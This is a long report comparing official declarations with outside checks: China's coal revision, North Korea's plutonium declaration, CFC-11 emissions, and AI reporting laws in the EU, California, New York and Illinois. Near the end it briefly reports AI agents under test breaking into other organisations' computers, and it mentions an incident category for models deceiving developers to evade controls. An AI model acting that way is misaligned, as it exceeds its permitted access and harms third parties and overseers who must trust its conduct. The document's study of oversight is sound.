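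Bloomberg New Energy Finance traced most of the missing coal to small illegal mines, which the government had often tried and failed to close. Their owners had an obvious reason not to report their output. Most of this coal went to factories, whose coal use is harder to track than that of power stations. *How modifications of China's energy data affect carbon mitigation targets*, by Zheng, Shan and colleagues, found that the revision affected the chemical and cement industries most, adding 434 million tonnes of raw coal to the chemical industry's recorded use over 2000–2012 and 425 million tonnes to the cement industry's.

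The census collected data only for 2013. The bureau corrected the earlier years by extrapolating backwards, so the new figure for 2012 is an estimate. The bureau did not publish its method.

The bureau had made similar corrections in 2006 and 2010, after the censuses for 2004 and 2008. It first put China's total energy use in 2003 at 1,318 million tonnes of coal equivalent. The three revisions raised that figure to 1,384 million, then 1,528 million and finally 1,562 million, almost 19 percent above the original. Growth rates have been more stable. Korsbakken and his colleagues examined 32 revised yearly growth rates for coal energy since 2001 and found an average change of 0.4 percentage points, with about a third of the changes downward. An outsider could therefore trust the reported direction of China's coal use more than its reported level.

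### Coal that nobody had burned

The bureau's own tables had shown signs of error for several years because coal supply and use did not balance. In 2009 supply, adjusted for trade and changes in stockpiles, exceeded recorded use by 55 million tonnes, according to David Fridley, an energy researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory quoted by NRDC. By 2012 the gap was 274 million tonnes, more than the total coal use of any country except China, the United States and India. Fridley said the gap was one reason the census collected energy data at the lowest local levels. After the revision, the gap for 2013 was only 6 million tonnes.

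The bureau eventually added 590 million tonnes to its figure for 2012, and the balance check had revealed less than half of that error. When an unregistered mine sells to an unregistered factory, the coal is missing from both sides of the balance and leaves no discrepancy. The bureau also had to raise its production figures, by up to 7 percent in energy terms.

Provincial figures were a second warning sign. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories*, added up the raw coal that China's provinces reported using in 2010 and got 3,910 million tonnes, compared with a national figure of 3,163 million. Emissions calculated from the two sets of energy data differed by 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as Japan emitted in a year.

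The bureau attributed such differences to the factors that provinces used to convert fuels into coal equivalent. But Guan and his colleagues found the gap in plain tonnes, which require no conversion. Officials also said that companies operating in several provinces counted the same coal twice, but critics thought this could not explain so large a gap.

Guan and his colleagues suggested two possible causes of the gap between the national and provincial figures. Small firms may have been missing from the statistics, making the national figure too low, or local officials may have exaggerated energy use to match their inflated output, making the provincial figures too high. The revision supports the first explanation because it moved the national figures close to the provincial ones, almost eliminating the gap for 2013. But it is not independent proof, since statisticians could also have closed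 the gap by adjusting their method until the totals matched, and outsiders could not check whether they had.

### How much carbon a tonne of coal contains

Even an accurate count of coal leaves its emissions uncertain. Analysts multiply the amount of coal by an emission factor, which depends on the coal's heat content, the carbon per unit of heat and the share of that carbon that burns. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2015), in *Reduced carbon emission estimates from fossil fuel combustion and cement production*, estimated these from 602 coal samples and checked them against data on 4,243 mines. For an average tonne of Chinese coal, the samples gave

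20.6 gigajoules × 26.32 kg of carbon per gigajoule × 0.92 = 499 kg of carbon

Each kilogram of carbon forms 44/12 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so the tonne emits about 1.83 tonnes.

Liu and his colleagues compared this with the default of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), 713 kilograms of carbon, and described the Chinese factor as about 40 percent lower. On these figures it is 30 percent lower, while the default is 43 percent higher than the Chinese factor. They concluded that a leading international database had overestimated China's 2013 emissions by 14 percent. Their paper came out in August 2015, the same month as the yearbook. Newspapers soon wrote that China had burned more coal than it had reported, while specialists debated whether each tonne contained less carbon than they had assumed.

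Teng and Zhu (2015), in *Which estimation is more accurate*, objected that the IPCC has no single default for all coal. Its figure of 713 is for coking coal, a high-quality type, and its figure for brown coal is 322. Liu and his colleagues had therefore compared an average for all Chinese coal with the default for a high-quality type. China's own emissions inventory for 2005 already used an average of 533. Liu and his colleagues had said this inventory was 12 percent too high, but its total included emissions from lime, steel and other sources that they had left out. On a like-for-like basis, Teng and Zhu put the difference at 7.6 percent.

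Zhu worked at an institute under the government commission responsible for that inventory, so she had an interest in defending it. But anyone can check the objection about coking coal against the IPCC's tables, and it seems correct.

The dispute makes only a modest difference to the 2015 revision. Chinese coal produces less heat per tonne, mainly because of its high ash content, but its carbon per unit of heat is within about 2 percent of the IPCC's value. Korsbakken and his colleagues calculated emissions from the coal's energy rather than its weight. When they varied the carbon content and the share burned over a deliberately wide range, the extra emissions for 2013 stayed between 895 million and 1 billion tonnes.

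### Recalculating a pledge

In 2009 China announced that by 2020 it would cut its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP by 40 to 45 percent from the 2005 level, according to ADB's *First Nationally Determined Contributions, 2016 (People's Republic of China)* (2016). Emissions per unit of GDP are called emissions intensity, and the cut is

1 − (intensity in the later year ÷ intensity in 2005)

A revision can change both numbers in the fraction. Zheng and her colleagues at the University of East Anglia and elsewhere calculated the cut by 2014 with both the old and the revised energy data. The table uses their figures. Its 2005 values are inferred from the targets they give for 2030, and the old value for 2014 is their extrapolation.

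| Emissions intensity | Old data | Revised data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 32.05 | 33.78 | +5% |
| 2014 | 22.45 | 25.24 | +12% |
| **Cut since 2005** | **30%** | **25%** | |

If the bureau had raised the 2005 and 2014 figures by the same percentage, the cut would still have been 30 percent. The cut shrank because the undercount had grown, so the 2014 figure rose by a larger percentage. Revising only 2005 would have increased the cut to 34 percent, and revising only 2014 would have reduced it to 21 percent. A government that wanted to improve its record could therefore correct the base year more thoroughly than later years. China's revision made its record look worse. Zheng and her colleagues projected that, if recent trends continued, China would reach the 40 percent cut in 2020 instead of 2018, which was still on time.

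For the same reason, an emission factor that is 10 percent too high in every year leaves the cut almost unchanged. But the correct factor depends on the mix of coal, and brown coal's share of Chinese output rose from 4.5 to 9 percent between 2005 and 2011. Teng and Zhu criticised Liu and his colleagues for applying the 2011 mix to every year.

The bureau also revises GDP, the denominator of carbon intensity, after a census, according to Carnegie, an American think tank. If it raised GDP for 2014 by 5 percent and left the 2005 figure unchanged, the 25 percent cut in intensity would become 29 percent without any change in emissions. In *China’s Policies and Actions for Addressing Climate Change (2016)*, an official report, China announced that intensity had fallen by 20 percent from 2011 to 2015, against a target of 17 percent. A reader cannot tell from such a percentage which versions of the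 coal and GDP data China used.

The revision affected other kinds of target differently. China also had a limit of 4.2 billion tonnes on its coal use in 2020. Under the old data, this allowed an increase of 670 million tonnes over 2012, but under the revised data it allowed only 80 million. China's promise that its emissions would peak around 2030 did not specify how high the peak would be, so the revision did not make the promise harder to keep. Zheng and her colleagues found that the projected peak was 12 to 18 percent higher with the revised data.

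### Weak counting or deceit

The evidence points mainly to weak counting rather than concealment. Chinese statisticians published tables that left hundreds of millions of tonnes of coal unaccounted for, and provincial totals that contradicted the national one. Anyone trying to hide coal use would have had good reason to remove these discrepancies, just as Soviet officials invented fin whales so that their declared catch would match their declared oil. The bureau also published the higher figures itself, in the year of the Paris negotiations.

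Dialogue Earth added that the revision raised the figures for non-fossil energy by an even larger percentage than those for coal. A government trying to look greener would have had little reason to hide its hydroelectric and wind power. But non-fossil energy was a much smaller part of the total, and under-reporting it would have done little harm to China's reputation, which weakens this argument.

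Some people further down the reporting chain probably concealed coal, especially the owners of illegal mines. Guan and his colleagues also thought that national energy-efficiency targets had unintentionally encouraged under-reporting. The CICERO researcher who wrote for Dialogue Earth in 2016 found little evidence for the popular theory that provincial leaders had inflated coal figures to help their careers, but he noted that nobody outside the bureau knew exactly how it had calculated the revisions. Outsiders can reasonably conclude that the bureau undercounted honestly, but they can't verify the size of the correction until it publishes its method.

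### The figures that reached the United Nations

Most of the faulty coal figures were in China's own yearbooks, and the IEA and other analysts copied them from there. Before the revision, China had sent the UN emissions inventories for only two years, 1994 and 2005. Its next report was due in December 2014 and arrived on 12 January 2017, according to UNFCCC's *Technical analysis of the first biennial update report of China* (2018).

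That report put China's 2012 greenhouse gas emissions, excluding forests and land use, at the equivalent of 11,896 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. China completed the report in 2016, so it could use the revised coal data for 2012. But for 2005 it repeated the old total of 7,467 million tonnes and said it would recalculate this later. The 2012 total was 59 percent higher than the 2005 total, but part of that increase may have come from the change in data.

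The UN's experts could do little to test the coal figures. China gave them only national totals for coal, oil and natural gas, saying that the detailed data were too extensive. The experts replied that more detail would make the report more transparent. Their mandate was to analyse the report's transparency and methods, and it did not include auditing Chinese factories or mines.

China's second report, submitted in June 2019, put its 2014 emissions at 12,301 million tonnes. UNFCCC's *Technical analysis of the second biennial update report of China* (2020) records this as an increase of 53.5 percent since 2005, which implies a recalculated 2005 total of about 8,014 million tonnes. That is 7 percent higher than the old 2005 total, probably in part because of the coal revision, although China may also have changed which sources it covered. Measured from the old total, emissions would have grown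 by 65 percent.

Further corrections were likely, because the five-year cycle put the next censuses in 2018 and 2023. Fridley did not expect another surprise as large as the one in 2015, because the bureau had by then collected detailed local energy data twice. In December 2024 China issued its first report under the Paris Agreement's rules, the *First Biennial Transparency Report on Climate Change* (2024). China's intensity pledge for 2030 still uses 2005 as the base year, so a census can change the country's measured progress by revising coal use from decades earlier.

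## Declarations contradicted by physical measurement: plutonium in 1992, CFC-11 in 2018

China's own statisticians found the missing coal, but in two other cases outsiders measured physical material, without help from insiders, and their results contradicted what governments had declared. In 1992 international inspectors analysed plutonium and nuclear waste in North Korea and concluded that the country had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that someone was probably making CFC-11, a gas that destroys ozone, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006. Neither group could tell how much plutonium or CFC-11 was missing from the declarations.

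### North Korea's initial declaration

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for inspection. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, but its inspection agreement took effect only in April 1992. It submitted its initial declaration on 4 May. Around that time, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported, its foreign minister, Kim Yong Nam, told a visiting delegation that the IAEA "will be able to see anything it likes", even facilities missing from the declaration.

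The declaration included a nearly finished plant at Nyongbyon for reprocessing, which means dissolving used reactor fuel to extract the plutonium formed in it. North Korea declared that it had reprocessed fuel there only once, in 1990, using damaged rods from a small reactor. Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA, described the result to the UN Security Council only as "a small quantity" of plutonium, according to IAEA (1993). North Korean officials also told him that an experiment in 1975–77 had yielded a few grams. They said they had then built the full plant without building a pilot plant first.

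### What the samples showed

Plutonium forms when uranium in reactor fuel absorbs neutrons. The longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the more of the plutonium turns into heavier isotopes (heavier atoms of the same element). The mix of isotopes therefore indicates how long the fuel was in use. Reprocessing leaves liquid waste with traces of the same plutonium, so plutonium and waste from a single operation should have the same mix of isotopes.

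Inspectors sampled the plutonium and waste that North Korea said came from its 1990 operation. Inconsistencies emerged in July 1992, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The plutonium did not fit North Korea's account of how long the fuel had been in the reactor, and it did not match the waste. Blix compared the two to gloves from different pairs. There should have been more waste somewhere to match the declared plutonium, and more plutonium to match the declared waste.

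The IAEA's analyses also suggested that North Korea had reprocessed fuel several times. Blix did not explain to the Council how its analysts had worked this out, but chemists have a standard way to date plutonium. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing normally removes the americium, which then builds up again. After t years the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is roughly

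2^(t / 14.3) − 1

The ratio is about 5 percent after one year and 16 percent after three. If all the plutonium came from one operation, it should give a single date.

These samples came from material that North Korea had handed over. Inspectors can also collect dust, soil, water or air and test it for traces of an activity, a method called environmental sampling. Dust wiped from a wall or a piece of equipment may contain enough particles to analyse, even if the operator has removed everything else.

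The samples were strong evidence that the declaration was wrong or incomplete, but the analysis could not show "whether there are grams or kilograms", as Blix put it. A drop of waste has the same mix of isotopes whether it comes from a bottle or a large tank. To estimate the amount of plutonium, the IAEA needed to find the rest of the waste or reconstruct the reactor's history. Waste was the more promising evidence because it is hard to hide. A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, but each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste.

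### The request for special inspections

The IAEA suspected that two undeclared sites at Nyongbyon held the missing waste. In September 1992 its officials briefly visited one of them, which looked like a one-storey building under military control. Satellite pictures taken during its construction showed a lower storey that landscaping now hid. Pictures of the other site from that autumn showed that someone was covering it with earth and had erased the road to it and planted trees. Blix attributed the information to "a third party", which a United Nations account identifies as the United States.

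The IAEA first asked for an informal visit, which it thought North Korea would find easier to accept. When that failed, the IAEA made a formal request on 9 February 1993 for special inspections. It had never before used this power to demand access to an undeclared site. North Korea refused, arguing that both sites were military and that the IAEA was relying on information from a third party. North Korea later accused some IAEA officials of joining a hostile country's plot.

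The objection to outside information had some merit, because a government could use selected pictures to get inspectors into a rival's military bases. But the doubt had come from the IAEA's own samples, and the pictures mainly suggested where to look for an answer. The IAEA also offered to discuss how to protect military secrets during a visit.

The IAEA's governing board endorsed the request on 25 February, and on 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the board found North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement and reported it to the Security Council. The board formally based its finding on the denial of access, so the IAEA did not have to prove that the declaration was false or establish how much plutonium was missing. If it had needed that proof, North Korea could have protected itself by keeping inspectors away from the evidence.

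Measuring selected fuel rods from the reactor would have given the IAEA another way to estimate the amount of plutonium, because it could have tested whether North Korea had removed and replaced fuel earlier. In May 1994 Blix warned that this chance would be lost within days because North Korea was unloading the reactor (Los Angeles Times, 1994). Outside analysts later thought that North Korea might already have separated enough plutonium for one or two weapons, but inspectors had not been able to measure the total.

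### Inferring CFC-11 emissions from the air

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 mainly to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required countries to end production by 2010, but old foam and equipment still contain the gas and leak it. Emissions should fall as this stock, known as the bank, shrinks.

Scientists at NOAA, the US oceanic and atmospheric agency, measure CFC-11 at remote sites around the world. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the gas's concentration fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017.

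The concentration was still falling because natural processes remove about 2 percent of the gas each year, as Associated Press (2018) reported. But a slower fall can mean higher emissions. The calculation is a balance, like the comparison of coal supplied with coal burned:

change in atmospheric stock = emissions − decay

Decay is roughly the stock divided by the gas's average lifetime, which Montzka and colleagues took as 57.5 years in their main estimate. The table uses a simplified version of the calculation, converting concentrations to tonnes with a formula from *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which gives about 22,600 tonnes for each part per trillion.

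| Parts per trillion, unless stated | 2002–2012 | Mid-2015 to mid-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Average concentration | About 247 | About 230 |
| Decay per year | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Measured fall per year | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Emissions per year | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| **Emissions per year in tonnes** | **About 50,000** | **About 68,000** |

With a fuller model, Montzka and colleagues estimated emissions of 54,000 tonnes a year for 2002–2012 and 67,000 for 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. The simplified version exaggerates the increase, partly because it treats the atmosphere as a single well-mixed box and uses slightly different years.

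The balance depends on the decay rate, which can vary. CFC-11 breaks down high in the atmosphere, so a change in air circulation could have slowed its removal. The researchers tested this by comparing the two hemispheres. Most emissions come from the north, and air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so higher emissions widen the difference in concentration between north and south. That difference had grown by half. It did not grow in simulations that used actual weather but held emissions constant after 2012. But the simulations showed that circulation probably explained part of the slower fall in concentration, and that the true increase in emissions might be as little as half the estimate.

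Faster leaks from old foam could also have explained the measurements, but only if the share of the stored gas that leaked each year had doubled in 15 years. The researchers thought this unlikely because demolition should release the gas gradually, and first in the rich countries that used most of the foam in the 1970s. American emissions, however, had fallen between 2008 and 2014. They concluded that someone was probably producing CFC-11 without reporting it.

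### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Measurements at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii gave the first indication of where the gas came from. After 2012, autumn air samples with more CFC-11 also tended to have higher levels of other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large quantities. The observatory was too far away for its measurements to locate the source precisely.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used stations much closer to the source, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. They combined the measured concentrations with weather data to work out where the polluted air had been. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* reports that emissions from eastern China had risen by around 7,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2017, mainly in and around the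 provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

This accounted for about 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The rest may have come from other parts of China or from other countries, but there were too few monitoring stations to tell.

Later measurements showed that global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the increase. Emissions from eastern China also returned to their earlier level. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for CFC-11, had fallen there one to two years earlier, which suggests that CFC-11 production was already declining in 2017 or 2018. The published findings led China to step up enforcement, but because of this earlier decline they may not explain the whole fall.

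Liu and colleagues have since argued that old foam explains more of the increase than earlier studies allowed. They modelled how long foam products last and how owners dispose of them. They estimated that, without any secret production, emissions would have averaged 43,000 tonnes a year for 2014–2018, with a range of 26,000 to 56,000. Measurements of the air implied about 69,000, give or take 10,000, so even their upper estimate falls short of the low end of the measured range. The fall in 2019 is also hard to explain with old foam alone, because foam already in walls and refrigerators keeps leaking even when a government enforces the ban on production.

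As in North Korea, measurement left the amount produced uncertain. Makers of insulating foam probably used most of the new CFC-11, and the foam traps much of the gas for decades. Later estimates of unreported production between 2013 and 2018 ranged from 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year, well above the increase in emissions.

### Illegal producers and false reports

The CFC-11 measurements did not show that the Chinese government had lied. If firms made the gas secretly and officials did not know, the official production figures were wrong but not falsified. North Korea's government controlled the reprocessing plant, so it could not plausibly blame a private company for an undeclared operation.

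China's enforcement campaign in 2018 found only small-scale illegal activity. According to Liu and colleagues, officials inspected 1,172 firms that made polyether, an ingredient of foam, and found ten small ones that had used some CFC-11. They also seized 29.9 tonnes of illegally produced gas, less than half a percent of one year's extra emissions from eastern China. The inspectors may have missed larger producers or arrived after many had stopped, and local officials may have protected some of them. Air measurements cannot show which of these happened, or when Beijing first knew.

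### Traces, baselines and institutions

Both checks relied on physical traces that the reporting government could not alter. North Korea could choose which plutonium to present, but it couldn't change the mix of isotopes to match its declaration. CFC-11 lasts for decades and spreads around the world, so NOAA could detect the extra emissions without visiting a factory or asking China's permission. Few activities leave such a widespread trace. The traces of AI training are mostly confined to the data centre, which makes them easier to hide or remove.

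A measurement also needs a baseline. For CFC-11, the baseline was a long record of steady decline. Scientists had expected the decline to speed up after 2002, and when it didn't, they took this as a gap in their understanding of the gas. If secret production had started earlier and grown slowly, they might have gone on blaming their estimates of leaks from old foam. In North Korea, the baseline was the government's declaration. It specified a reactor, a batch of fuel and a single operation, so inspectors could calculate what the samples should contain and contradict it more easily than they could have contradicted a vaguer one.

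Someone must also be ready to take the measurements and act on them. NOAA was already collecting air samples for scientific purposes, and the Montreal Protocol gave other governments a forum to press for action. The IAEA had inspectors and laboratories, but had only recently begun to look seriously beyond declared sites. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the IAEA's earlier system was designed around declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Governments strengthened the system after Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, but the IAEA still depends partly on tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret facilities, as it did at Nyongbyon.

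## What AI developers and governments must report, 2023–2026

North Korea had to declare its nuclear material to an international agency before inspectors could test the declaration. AI companies report to national or state authorities, under rules that are at most a few years old. Their reports mostly describe safety practices and contain few figures, so outsiders have less to contradict than when a country reports its whale catch or budget deficit.

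### The American order of 2023

In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the US Department of Commerce if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They had to describe the training, say who held the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), explain how they protected the weights, and give the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

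In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to collect these reports every quarter. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and no general federal reporting duty has replaced it.

### Compute thresholds

The order's threshold remains in state law. California and New York regulate models whose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them, exceeds 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company that trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission but falls outside both state laws.

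Both states count later training as well as the original run toward the threshold. Suppose a company uses 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model and another 0.8 × 10²⁵ to refine it. The total is 1.04 × 10²⁶, just above the threshold. If the company classes the second stage as a separate experiment, it can treat the model as unregulated, much as Greece kept payments to state companies out of its deficit by calling them share purchases.

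The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists what a developer must publish about a new model, including its release date, languages and intended uses. The list does not include training compute, so California would not see the calculation. A company that decides it is below the threshold publishes nothing. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, and it must consider whether outsiders could verify which models they cover.

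### The European AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring companies to report a figure. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ FLOP in training. It must also keep technical documentation that records the computing resources used in training, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. For models above the threshold, the company must test for serious risks and report serious incidents without undue delay.

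A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Companies that sign it promise to send the AI Office a safety report on each of these models and to report incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate a model itself, restrict access to it and impose fines. The Commission can therefore test a company's claims against the model, whereas Eurostat had no comparable way to test Greek accounts before 2010.

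### California, New York and Illinois

All three state laws require companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework, which explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. California defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The laws also require these companies, when they release a new model, to summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They may do this in a system card, the report that developers often publish with a model.

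They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. California asks for these every three months but lets the company choose another reasonable schedule. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a company needs the state's agreement to use a different schedule. New York's current guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after each quarter ends, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

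The table compares the state laws with the AI Act and with two voluntary schemes.

| Rule | Main reports | Deadlines | Who may check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice of passing 10²⁵ FLOP, technical documentation, serious incidents | Two weeks for the notice, documentation on request | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
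| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Safety framework, model reports, internal risk summaries, critical incidents | Model report by release, incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services, attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California, plus registration | Registration by 1 January 2027, incidents within 72 hours | DIGIT (a new state office), attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
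| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Much as in New York, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Incidents within 72 hours, audit summary within 30 days | Outside auditor, attorney general | $3 million per violation |
| OECD reporting framework | Answers to a questionnaire on managing AI risks | Voluntary | Readers of the published answers | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Commitments on internal controls and outside auditors | Voluntary | Outside auditor | None |

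The Illinois incident deadline comes from Particle News' *Illinois Passes SB315 Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits for Frontier AI*, and the penalty from Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Both articles described the bill before the governor signed it.

The shorter deadline in New York and Illinois applies only to events that count as critical safety incidents. California and New York use the same four categories of incident. The first two require death or bodily injury, caused either by loss of control of a model or by theft of, or tampering with, its weights. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers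 and did $5 million of damage without hurting anyone, its developer would probably have to report the incident only if it fell under the fourth category.

New York has done more than California to fund and staff its oversight. Large developers must cover DIGIT's costs in proportional shares, so the office does not have to depend on a small public budget as the environmental secretariats did. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks.

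### False statements

SB 53 forbids developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither ban applies if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a company could break the law by making a careless claim it honestly believed. New York copied these provisions almost word for word.

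The ban covers statements about risk, so it might not cover a false compute figure unless the company used the figure to support a claim about safety. The ban applies to every developer above the compute threshold, but both states' civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a company with $400 million in revenue could break the ban without facing these penalties.

A million-dollar penalty is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. If a false statement saved a company $10 million by avoiding a delayed release, a single penalty would not deter it, even if the company were certain to be caught. But the state could count several violations, and the damage to the company's reputation might cost more than the penalty. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million.

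New York also fines companies $1,000 a day for false information in their registrations. But a registration mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, so it contains little about training or safety unless DIGIT asks for more.

Supporters and critics of SB 53 disagree about how much checking it provides. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says that the law trusts companies to produce the evidence and empowers government bodies to verify it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, leaving the state to rely on news reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions.

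The text of the law mostly supports the critics. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but it has no right under the law to inspect a company's computers or test its models. The attorney general can investigate and sue, but first needs a reason to suspect wrongdoing. A company may black out trade secrets and security details from the documents it publishes. It must keep the full versions for five years, which would help an investigator but not an outside researcher.

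Incident reports and internal risk summaries are exempt from public records laws in both California and New York. California will publish anonymous totals from 2027 and New York from 2028, so nobody outside government will be able to check the reports against independent data, as Cavallo did with Argentina's inflation figures. Governments could still compare the reports they receive. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sharing them through an existing platform for financial regulators. If a company described the same incident differently to New York and California, officials would have grounds to ask why. Matching reports would be weak evidence that they were accurate, because the company wrote both.

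### Outside audits

Of the three states, only Illinois requires outside audits. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, an independent auditor must check each year whether the company has followed its framework, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report.

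The ban on financial interests should prevent the worst conflicts, such as an auditor who owns shares in the developer. But the developer still chooses the auditor, who may want to be hired again next year. That is a reason to be lenient, though a weaker one than the bonus that Soviet inspectors shared with their crews. The audit also measures a company against promises it wrote itself, so a developer with a vague framework could pass more easily than one that had promised specific tests.

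### Protection for employees

Insiders supplied the best evidence in the whaling case, but they waited until the Soviet Union had collapsed. SB 53 is meant to make it safe for some employees to speak sooner. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues that it has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Employees can sue and recover their legal fees.

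These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility. An engineer who ran the training computers and noticed a false compute figure might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting that the company had broken SB 53. The new protections also don't cover giving documents to a newspaper.

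New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois's law and California's SB 53 both require large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, give the reporting employee monthly updates and inform directors every quarter. The firm nevertheless presents these three requirements as the reason the Illinois rules are stronger than California's.

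### Voluntary reports

The OECD opened a voluntary reporting framework in February 2025. Companies answer questions about how they follow a code of conduct agreed by the G7 governments, and the OECD publishes their answers. It has no power to audit the answers or to punish a company for a false one.

The White House accord is also voluntary, and a company that broke its commitments would face no legal penalty under it. Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" AI development. The companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the approach the executives endorsed in Washington as favouring self-regulation over government oversight.

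### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. In one set, the Office asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply, and if the replies are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself.

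The safety requests followed incidents in which AI agents under test broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three organisations' computers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says that the AI Office found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, perhaps partly because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

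On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she also said the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. If so, some reports will be incomplete even when the company is honest, as the Sri Lankan government's count of its unpaid bills was. A heavier fine would give a company a reason to monitor its agents better, but it would not help recover incidents the company had never recorded.

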